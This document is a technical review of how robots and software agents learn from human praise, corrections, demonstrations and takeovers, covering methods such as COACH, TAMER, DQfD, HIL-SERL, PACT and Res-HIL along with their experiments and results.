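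On average, about 70% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Most teachers gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have stopped punishing because the robot didn't visibly react. Teachers also gave rewards more often as training went on. Several said they had come to realise their feedback was helping, even when it had no immediate effect.

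All but one of the teachers succeeded, so these habits didn't make teaching impossible. However, in another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action and found significant improvements on several measures in a second user study. Later, adding a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward channel to encourage the robot.

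### Praise that a reward maximiser would exploit

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people expect a learner to collect rewards or to interpret them as comments on its actions. Participants taught virtual dogs to walk along a path from S to the house, H, without entering the garden, marked #.

```
.  .  H
.  #  #
S  #  #
```

Each of 39 people saw 24 dogs make one move each. The participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

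Someone who expected the dogs to maximise reward would avoid creating a loop with a positive total reward, but hardly any participants avoided it. One such loop goes up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden, back to where the dog started. The responses to these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and to more than zero for 36 of the 39 participants. The participants knew that dogs like praise, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

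Most participants fell into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. A dog could maximise those rewards by walking back and forth. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser.

Ho and colleagues concluded that people mostly use rewards and punishments to communicate whether an action is correct. This is a good reason not to add praise to the agent's reward, but it doesn't favour COACH over TAMER, because neither method does this. The methods differ in whether they treat a person's comment on an action as also depending on how well the learner has been behaving.

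### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. Participants had to train it to reach a goal as fast as possible without walking on certain green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog started out bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, away from the goal. A good dog took the shortest safe route.

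In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as the researchers had described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers then compared people's responses to the first step of that episode, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the step left | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
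| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

So people tended to praise the same step if their dog had been bad and criticize it otherwise. Responses to the bad dog differed significantly from responses to each of the other two dogs, whose responses did not differ significantly from each other. TAMER and Advise assume that feedback on an action does not depend on the learner's current policy, so they would have to treat this difference as noise.

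The advantage can account for the change of sign because it compares an action with what the learner does on average. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues consider a learner with three actions, worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the state is worth about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1. If it nearly always takes the best action, the state is worth about 3, and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The sign for the robot's retreat from the rug changed in the same way once the robot had learned to go up.

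Feedback based on the advantage also matches several strategies that animal trainers learn. Trainers give larger rewards for larger improvements and reduce their praise as an animal masters a behaviour. They also reward an imperfect action while it is still progress, then punish it once the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues call this last strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the algorithm in Griffith and colleagues' paper of that name.

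The advantage doesn't fit all three groups, though. When a dog that always takes the alright route steps left, it is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of that step is zero. People responded with −18.3 on average, which was no kinder than their response to the good dog, whose behaviour had got worse. They seem to have compared the step with the route they wanted as well as with the dog's earlier behaviour. Wang (2020), one of the researchers who developed COACH, suggests in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* that trainers may become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level.

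### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH changes the agent's policy directly. Let π(s,a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, which depends on a set of adjustable parameters θ. Let ρ be the discounted reward the agent can expect from the start. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ increases fastest:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a).

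Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, counting later visits less, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter.

The second sum covers every action, but the agent can only try one at a time. It takes action a with probability π(s,a), so dividing by that probability keeps common actions from counting too much. After each step, the agent can therefore make the update

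Δθ = α [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] Q(s,a),

which points in the right direction on average.

The next step is to subtract from Q some number v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. This makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the v(s) terms cancel. If v(s) is the value of the state, what remains of Q is the advantage. Actor-critic algorithms usually train a second component, the critic, to estimate it. COACH has no such component and uses the person's feedback, f, instead:

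Δθ = α [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] f.

Suppose the robot next to the rug is equally likely to go up or right. It has a numerical preference for each action, and the difference between the two preferences determines the probabilities (a "softmax" policy). With α = 1, praise of +1 for going up raises that preference by 0.5 and lowers the preference for going right by 0.5, so the probability of going up rises from 50% to 73%. If that probability were already 90%, the same praise would raise it only to about 92%. If the trainer does nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

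The convergence result assumes that the average feedback on each action equals Q(s,a) − v(s) under the agent's current policy. Under this assumption, COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exactly this feedback, and that in practice people estimate the policy from the agent's actions. A teacher would also have to anticipate how the agent will behave later, because Q depends on that too.

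Some departures from this ideal are harmless. If a teacher adds the same amount of encouragement to every action in a state, only v(s) changes. If a teacher responds to a random half of the steps, the average feedback halves, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. However, teachers in half of the large groups in Ho and colleagues' study praised steps both towards the house and away from it, so a COACH agent could learn from them to stay on the path but not which way to walk.

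### Praise after the dog has learned the task

Once a learner always takes the right action, the advantage of that action is zero. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people's praise also falls to zero. In one experiment, 41 people trained a single dog over 13 "game days". The dog was scripted to improve for four days and then perform perfectly for seven. On the twelfth day, it walked the loop through the garden.

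Praise for the correct steps along the path fell steadily, as the advantage model would predict, but on the twelfth day it still averaged 0.43, close to the scale's "Good dog!" mark. The responses to the whole loop added up to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Under the advantage model, the total should have been clearly negative, since the correct steps would have earned nothing and the two steps down into the garden would have earned punishment.

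This is evidence that the advantage doesn't exactly describe people's feedback, but it is less of a problem for COACH. The algorithm can still work if praise never stops, as long as the differences in feedback between actions are right. The convergence result still applies if people who give 0.43 for the right step would give suitably less for each of the others.

The same series of experiments supports another of COACH's assumptions, that people can work out the learner's current policy. In an experiment with 37 people and an eight-day script, participants' ratings of a dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with how reliably it chose the right action. Their ratings of its daily improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. The dogs lived in a yard of nine squares and differed only in how often they made mistakes, so a robot that acts on camera images would presumably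 be harder to judge.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observed that some trainers deliberately use a lack of feedback as a signal, and designed two algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account. COACH always treats silence as a sign that the policy needs no change at that point. With a trainer who only punishes mistakes, it can still learn from the punishments but not from the approval that silence implies. Wang accepts that real feedback is richer and less predictable than the advantage, and leaves a better model to future research.

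### Delays, and signals that cover a longer period

MacGlashan and colleagues estimated that people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The real-time version of COACH therefore applies each feedback signal to what the robot was doing six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier.

It also spreads the signal over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, a record of recent behaviour that gradually fades:

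e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The first line uses the state and action from six steps ago. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly an action's weight shrinks as it gets older. With λ = 0.95, the weight halves in about 0.45 seconds. With λ = 0.9999, this takes almost four minutes.

The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The first two used the shorter trace, so they mostly affected the last second or so of behaviour. The +4 button used the longer trace and could reinforce a whole sequence of actions. This saves the trainer from judging every step, but it also rewards any mistakes in the sequence, as an ordinary reward at the end of an attempt would.

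Wang describes a pilot study in which some enthusiastic trainers gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning. A signal every few steps suits a short eligibility trace, because a long one also applies each signal to many actions that the trainer has already judged. Wang therefore recommends at least two feedback channels, one for the latest action and one for longer stretches of behaviour.

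### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing. One of the researchers used the buttons of a game controller to teach it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- Push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
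- Hide: turn away from the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder.

The robot learned each of the five behaviours in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. The researchers used the same settings for all of them.

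The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For the alternate behaviour, the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then learned to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects in the room, it went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a +4 to reinforce everything it had done on the way. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

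Given the same camera information, TAMER learned only the first three behaviours. It tended to forget what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, so the robot drifted off course on its way back. It also had no way to reinforce the long sequence of actions in lure training.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to how TAMER interprets praise, and built a case that reliably produced it. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by pressing the praise button many times in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one strong signal. They then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it moved forward.

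Suppose TAMER predicted approval of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single press gives a signal of 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for staying still becomes

4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5.

This is now less than 3, so the robot moves forward. The praise lowered TAMER's estimate of the action because it was weaker than TAMER had predicted. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action it applies to more likely, so a trainer can safely praise less as the robot improves.

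These trials provide some evidence of controllability. The trainer could teach the robot opposite behaviours, such as following the ball and hiding from it, without anyone writing a reward function. The alternate behaviour also required the robot to keep one skill while learning another. But the researchers describe their results as qualitative and give no success rates. They also don't report trying to replace a learned behaviour later or testing how long the robot retained it.

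The only trainer had helped design the algorithm, and the researchers had hand-built the image features to detect the colours of these two objects. A person without that knowledge might need much longer, or fail. The comparison with TAMER has a similar weakness, because the trainer deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH but can make TAMER unlearn the behaviour. Someone trained to use TAMER could partly avoid this by keeping the strength of praise constant.

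### Three kinds of simulated feedback

The conference version of the paper adds a simulation that compares COACH, TAMER and Q-learning with three kinds of teacher. The agent starts in one corner of an 8-by-5 grid and has to reach the next corner along the same edge, without crossing the six squares in between. The teachers gave the following feedback:

- Task feedback: +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise.
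- Action feedback: the same, plus +1 for every action that matches an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback: the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

Each combination ran 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with one, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action | Performs badly because of loops | Best | Slightly worse than TAMER |
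| Improvement | Poor for most of the run; 14% of runs still bad after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, and only COACH could handle all three kinds. This matters if trainers mix their strategies, as the experiments with virtual dogs suggest they do.

A program calculated the improvement feedback as the advantage under the agent's actual policy, so COACH's better results with this feedback show how it performs with an ideal teacher. The comparison also used a simplified version of TAMER that added each signal to a running total for the action, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the signal. The 29% failure rate is therefore only a rough guide to how the original would have done.

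Wang also varied how often the simulated teacher gave improvement feedback. TAMER failed to converge when it received feedback on fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed about the same at every level from 30% up. This suggests COACH would be less work for the teacher, though the simulated teacher stayed silent at random, unlike people.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The TurtleBot could learn quickly partly because the researchers had already told it which colours to look for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-built features with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. They tested this version, Deep COACH, in Minecraft, where the agent could walk forward or turn left or right in a square room with a gold block in the middle.

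Part of Deep COACH's network learned to compress images from 10,000 images of random play before any person gave feedback, a step Deep TAMER also used. Deep COACH also stores each feedback signal with up to ten steps that led to it, and reuses it many times. Two of the researchers acted as trainers and slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves enough time to react.

In the first task, the agent had to walk to the gold block. In the second, it had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. The patrol tests what a trainer can communicate, because a simple reward for reaching each corner would teach an ordinary reinforcement learner to stand in one corner and collect it repeatedly. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. In the first task, most signals were negative and came early, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved.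 The large share of criticism contrasts with the praise that untrained teachers gave Sophie.

Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached the gold block consistently after a few episodes, although Deep TAMER needed many feedback signals before its behaviour changed. In the patrol task, Deep TAMER followed the edge of the room but kept stopping. The original COACH, which uses a simple weighted sum instead of a network with several trainable layers, failed at both tasks. It sometimes came to favour one action so strongly that feedback could no longer change its behaviour.

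Deep COACH avoids this by rewarding the network for keeping the probabilities of the three actions close together, while the agent always takes the most likely one. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the trainer has to change the difference between two preferences by only about 0.3 to make the agent choose another action. At 90%, 5% and 5%, the necessary change is about 2.9.

This makes behaviour easier to correct, but probably also easier to lose by accident. Towards the end of the patrol task, a few updates from stored feedback sometimes made the Deep COACH agent cut through the middle of the room. It almost always recovered after a few more updates, whereas Deep TAMER sometimes lost the patrol behaviour for good. The evidence for this difference is three runs per method. Arumugam and colleagues chose the settings through informal tuning and trained the agents themselves, and they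 don't claim that most users would succeed.

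## Demonstrations and corrections in simulation and on robots

A robot that has to push a memory card into its slot will learn little from a trainer who presses "bad" after every failed attempt, because nearly all of its movements fail. The Deep COACH agent had only three actions, while a robot arm can move in any direction at many speeds. Someone who knows how to insert the card can instead show the robot the movement, either before it starts learning or when it makes a mistake.

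### Starting from a demonstration

In 1996 Stefan Schaal studied how a demonstration could speed up reinforcement learning. He used it to initialize the action values, the state values, the policy, or a model that predicts how the system responds to each action. On most problems, only learners with such a model learned much faster. After a person demonstrated balancing a pole for 30 seconds, a robot arm learned to balance it in a single trial.

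Action values are harder to learn from a demonstration because it covers only what the demonstrator did. If a person steers the robot round the rug, the recording contains nothing about the value of moving onto it. A neural network will still output a value for that move, and before training this value is arbitrary. Q-learning values each square as if the robot will take the action with the highest estimated value there. If the move onto the rug has the highest estimate, at 0.9, the square next to the rug is also valued at 0.9, and the error then spreads back to earlier squares.

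Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this by adding a penalty during training:

max over a [Q(s,a) + l(a)] − Q(s,a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network values the demonstrated action, going up, at 0.3 and stepping right at 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 + 0.8) − 0.3 = 1.4. The penalty disappears only when the network values the demonstrated action at least 0.8 higher than any other. The method, DQfD, combines this penalty with ordinary Q-learning updates. The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone, then starts to play and learns from its own experience using only the Q-learning updates. It keeps the demonstrations in memory permanently and continues to train on them.

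DQfD learned from human demonstrations on 42 Atari games, each of which a person had played between three and twelve times. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The demonstrations for each game took only about 6 to 84 minutes of play (5,574 to 75,472 steps at 15 actions per second).

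DQfD also outscored the best demonstration in 14 games, while an agent that only imitated the person did worse than the person in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, DQfD scored 4,740, against 3,706 for the best earlier deep reinforcement learning method. The benefit of demonstrations depended on how the algorithm used them. On the two games where Hester and colleagues compared methods, two earlier approaches that only added the same demonstrations to the agent's memory did much worse.

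*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* describes R2D3, an agent that solved several tasks on which other leading methods never succeeded in tens of billions of steps. Because those methods never succeeded, the saving from demonstrations on these tasks is too large to measure.

### Nudging an action up or down

A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task, and it may not cover the mistakes the robot will make. Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH), which Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced in 2015, requires less of the teacher, who watches the robot and signals "more" or "less" for a quantity such as speed or steering angle without having to name the right value. A signal of +1 means the action was too small, whereas in Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, also abbreviated COACH, it means the action was good.

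The robot computes its action as a weighted sum of features f, with weights θ. After each signal h, which is +1 or −1, it makes the update

θ ← θ + α h e f,

where e is a fixed step size that the user chooses beforehand. The learning rate α comes from a second model, H(s), which predicts the teacher's next correction in that situation. The rate is the size of this prediction, |H(s)|, so corrections that keep pointing the same way produce large changes, and corrections that alternate produce small ones.

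Suppose a robot approaches a ball at 0.50 metres per second, with e = 0.2 and a single feature equal to 1. H starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards each new signal. The first "less" moves H to −0.3, so the speed falls by 0.06 to 0.44. A second "less" moves H to −0.51, and the speed falls to 0.34. If the teacher then signals "more", H rises to about −0.06, and the speed increases by only 0.01. The correction is small because the method assumes that a change of direction means the speed is close to right. For fast tasks, the method spreads each signal over several recent actions, using the same model of human delay as TAMER.

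Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar tested the method on four standard learning problems and also used it to teach humanoid soccer robots to dribble a ball. On the standard problems, it learned faster and reached better final performance than ordinary reinforcement learning and other interactive methods, and it outperformed people who tried to control the systems themselves. A teacher can therefore improve a movement that they could not carry out, which is an advantage over demonstration.

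Later experiments combined the nudges with reinforcement learning on two simulated balancing tasks and three physical systems. The combination learned faster and reached better policies than either method alone. Learning from the task's reward as well also made the learner more robust to mistaken corrections than learning from nudges alone. The approach suits actions that can be adjusted up or down, unlike a soccer player's choice of which teammate to pass to.

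### Pushing the robot's arm

People who work next to a robot arm sometimes push it when it moves in a way they dislike. A conventional compliant robot gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person may have to keep pushing. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective.

Their robot plans a path ξ that minimises a cost, θ·Φ(ξ). The features Φ add up quantities along the path, such as the arm's height above the table, and the weights θ determine how much each one matters. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected path ξ′. It then updates the weights:

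θ ← θ − α [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)].

Suppose the planned path has a total height of 10 and the corrected path has 6. With α = 0.05, the weight on height rises by 0.2, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. One push can therefore change later movements that the person did not correct directly, which a correction to a single action may not do.

Ten people tried this with a seven-jointed arm on household tasks such as carrying a cup. They used less effort and spent less time pushing the robot when it learned than when it gave way without learning.

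The update can go wrong if the person cares about something that the features leave out. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a laptop for fear of a spill, but the robot's only features are the arm's height and distance from the person. If the push brings the arm closer to the person, the robot will infer that they want it close. More pushes of the same kind will strengthen that inference, just as systematic misreadings mislead HELiX and Advise.

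In 2018, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot first check how well its features explain the push. If a much gentler push would have changed those features by the same amount, the person probably wanted something the features don't capture, and the robot should learn little from the push. This makes the robot less likely to learn the wrong thing, but it still can't learn to avoid the laptop. Someone has to add a feature for the laptop or push the robot again each time.

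### Taking over the controls

With DAgger, the expert has to name the right action while the learner stays in control, which is difficult for someone used to steering a car and feeling it respond. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the expert take the wheel instead:

1. The policy controls the robot while the expert watches.
2. When the expert thinks the robot is getting into trouble, they take over and bring it back to safety.
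3. The learner adds only the states and actions from the takeover to its earlier demonstrations.
4. The learner retrains its policy to predict the expert's action in every recorded state, then tries again.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on driving, in simulation and with a real car. The learner had to steer past parked cars on a two-lane road.

More recent evidence comes from *PathTime-VLA* by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They used a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on many robot tasks that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They adapted it to three tasks with 30 demonstrations each, and it succeeded in 43 of 60 test runs. They then added takeovers, bringing the data to 60 recordings per task, and success rose to 57 of 60. The whole gain came from inserting a peg (from 9 to 19 successes out of 20) and opening a microwave (from 15 to 19). Putting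 tape in a drawer stayed at 19.

The takeovers doubled the data, so 30 more ordinary demonstrations might have produced part of the same gain. It still makes sense that takeovers helped most with inserting a peg, since small alignment errors lead to situations that successful demonstrations rarely contain.

### Takeovers as experience for reinforcement learning

HG-DAgger treats whatever the expert did as correct, so the robot also learns the expert's hesitations and clumsy movements. HIL-SERL, the system Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead treats takeovers as experience from which the robot can learn what leads to success.

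The operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then rewards the robot only when it completes the task. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while the operator watches, ready to take over with a three-dimensional mouse.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data. The demonstration store holds the demonstrations and the operator's actions during takeovers. The practice store holds the robot's own actions as well as the takeovers. Each update draws half of its examples from each store. If the demonstration store has 5,000 steps and the practice store has 50,000, the learner will use each takeover step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps, so a few minutes of human control can have a large influence.

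For each example, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take next. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A takeover that leads to success raises the estimates for its actions, but the robot can still learn better ones.

Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot will then overestimate the value of the states it reached before each takeover. They found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

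The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on ten tasks, six of which appear below. Both methods had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers per attempt. Each success rate comes from 100 test runs.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time (hours) | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
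| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also succeeded every time on the other four. A perfect score in 100 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the differences in the table are far larger than that for every task except the cable clip, where HG-DAgger was only 5 percentage points behind. The robot was also faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average instead of 9.6.

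Luo and colleagues report an average of 49.7% for imitation, which includes two tasks where they used plain copying because takeovers were impractical. HG-DAgger averaged 54.2% on the ten tasks where they used it.

Since both methods learned from takeovers, this comparison mainly shows the benefit of adding a reward and letting the robot practise. To test the takeovers themselves, the researchers trained a version without them on 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or 30. It inserted the memory card in 48% of runs and never fitted the dashboard panel. A version with neither demonstrations nor takeovers failed completely on both tasks. So on these two tasks, far more demonstrations did not make up for the lack of takeovers.

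The two tasks without takeovers show that corrections aren't always necessary. One was flipping an object in a pan, and the other was knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Nobody can usefully correct a whip in mid-flight, so the robot learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts. After 75 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 100 test runs, while copying 50 demonstrations gave a success rate of 8%.

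### Credit for the mistakes before a takeover

A successful attempt in which an operator took over usually includes the mistake that led to the takeover. For example, if a robot inserting a card drifts away from the slot and the operator brings it back and inserts the card, the reward at the end can also raise the value assigned to the drift. Liu, Liu and colleagues designed PACT to correct this (*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026).

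PACT first trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from there until progress recovers, or until the operator steps in. It then compares two actions at the moment of the takeover, the operator's and the one the policy would have taken. The operator has shown by intervening that theirs is better, so any higher value for the policy's action must be an error:

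gap = max(Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, operator's action), 0).

PACT subtracts the full gap from the learning target of the last marked step, and less of it from the targets of earlier marked steps. Suppose the robot's value estimate is 0.7 for its own action and 0.5 for the operator's. If the last marked step has a target of 0.6, PACT lowers it to 0.4. If the estimate is higher for the operator's action, the gap is 0 and the targets stay the same. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

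Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. The table shows the average across tasks and the results for assembly, the hardest task. The intervention rate is the share of training steps in which the operator was in control.

| | HIL-SERL, average | PACT, average | HIL-SERL, assembly | PACT, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 58.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% | 62.5% |
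| Intervention rate | 47.1% | 32.3% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Training time (minutes) | 80.7 | 63.0 | 142.6 | 122.1 |

PACT was better on all five tasks by all three measures, so it saved the operator's effort as well as robot time. But at these rates, teaching the assembly task would still have required the operator to steer the robot for nearly an hour with PACT and about 80 minutes with HIL-SERL. With either method, the operator would also have had to pay attention for the rest of the session.

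### Corrections to a pretrained robot model

HIL-SERL and PACT start with a network that has learned to process images, but must learn the movements for each task. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead started from a vision-language-action model. They adapted it to each task with demonstrations, then froze it and trained a small second network to adjust its movements.

BEE uses corrections to decide how much freedom the second network should have. A correction model predicts how the operator would change a proposed movement, and how much the operator's corrections vary in each direction. The learner then looks for the movement with the highest value while limiting

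the average over all directions of (distance from the predicted correction)² / (variance of the corrections).

Suppose operators always shift a charger sideways to within about 1 millimetre of the same position, but their corrections in height vary by about 4 millimetres. A movement that is 2 millimetres off in both directions scores 4 for the sideways error and 0.25 for the height error. The robot therefore has to follow the operators closely where they agree, but can look for a better movement where their corrections vary.

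Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated one, giving each method that learned online the same amount of new data. Of the two rival methods, RLT also learns from corrections but doesn't distinguish between directions, and DSRL can't use corrections.

| Method | Charging a phone | Hanging up a snack bag | Aligning a cloth | Placing a bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
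| Pretrained model alone | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The pretrained model accounts for most of BEE's success at charging a phone, but for none of it at hanging up a snack bag. RLT made the robot worse at the phone task at first, although it reached 96.7% with about three times the data. Corrections can therefore disrupt a skill the robot already has if the learner uses them poorly. BEE still needed supervision. While it was learning to align the cloth, the operator was in control 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% for RLT.

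### How much the corrections contribute

The comparisons so far mix several sources of improvement. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for separating them, because it tests HIL-SERL independently and also removes parts of its own method one at a time.

Res-HIL starts with a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations. It freezes this policy and learns an adjustment to add to each of its actions. When an operator takes over, Res-HIL trains the adjustment to match the difference between the operator's action and the frozen policy's. It also subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each of the three steps before a takeover (0.05 at the last step, 0.03 at the one before it and 0.018 at the earliest), which is a simpler way to assign blame than PACT's.

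Training lasted 20 minutes for the easier of two peg tasks and 45 minutes for each of the others. HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% and 94% of runs on the peg tasks, but it failed completely at threading a cable round an obstacle and plugging it in. Res-HIL completed the cable task in 88% of runs with two cameras and 100% with three.

The pretrained policy was not enough to produce this difference. In another test, a version with the same frozen policy and with takeovers, but without Res-HIL's three additions, also scored 0% on the cable tasks. On the easier peg task it reached 24%, below the 36% of the frozen policy alone. When the researchers removed the additions one at a time on that task, the direct imitation of corrections mattered most. Without it, success after 30 minutes was 20%, while the full method reached 100% in 8 minutes.

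These results show that the value of a takeover depends heavily on the algorithm. HIL-SERL's own results show that it can learn well without imitating its operator, but Res-HIL succeeded only with imitation. The evidence for the separate parts comes from one easy task, so their importance may differ on other tasks.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also report how long it took to collect 100 demonstrations, so the teacher's time can be compared. The table assumes that 20 demonstrations took a fifth as long and that the teacher watched all of training.

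| Task | Copying 100 demonstrations | Res-HIL with 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 84% for 30 minutes | 100% for 26 minutes |
| Peg, hard | 60% for 30 minutes | 96% for 51 minutes |
| Ventilation lid | 80% for 45 minutes | 100% for 54 minutes |
| Cable, two cameras | 80% for 60 minutes | 88% for 57 minutes |
| Cable, three cameras | 92% for 60 minutes | 100% for 57 minutes |

On three of the five tasks, supervised practice gave better results than copying with slightly less of the teacher's time. On the other two it took more of the teacher's time, so more demonstrations might have closed part of the gap. Supervised practice therefore has an advantage over copying, but a much smaller one than it appears when only demonstrations are counted.

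Reinforcement learning on the task's reward can make a robot faster than corrections alone do. With takeovers, Huang and colleagues' robot reached 57 successes out of 60, but the operators had only shown it where to move, not how fast it could safely go. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust its speed and path. It succeeded about as often, 58 times out of 60, and its successful runs took 39% to 52% less time.

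A reward can also lead the robot away from what the teacher wanted. In the ventilation lid test, the robot had to insert one edge before the other, because pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL followed this order in 84% of runs and pushed the lid straight through in the rest. Res-HIL followed the order every time, possibly because it imitated its operator, though this is only one task. None of these comparisons tested whether a teacher could later replace one way of doing a task with another.

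The effect of the operator's skill is harder to assess. HIL-SERL scored 100% on every task in the laboratory that developed it, but averaged 58% in PACT's comparison and failed both cable tasks in Res-HIL's. Besides the operators, the tasks, robots and training times differed, and both later groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods. Still, an operator who knows when to take over and how soon to hand back control probably gets better results from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test a broader range of operators.

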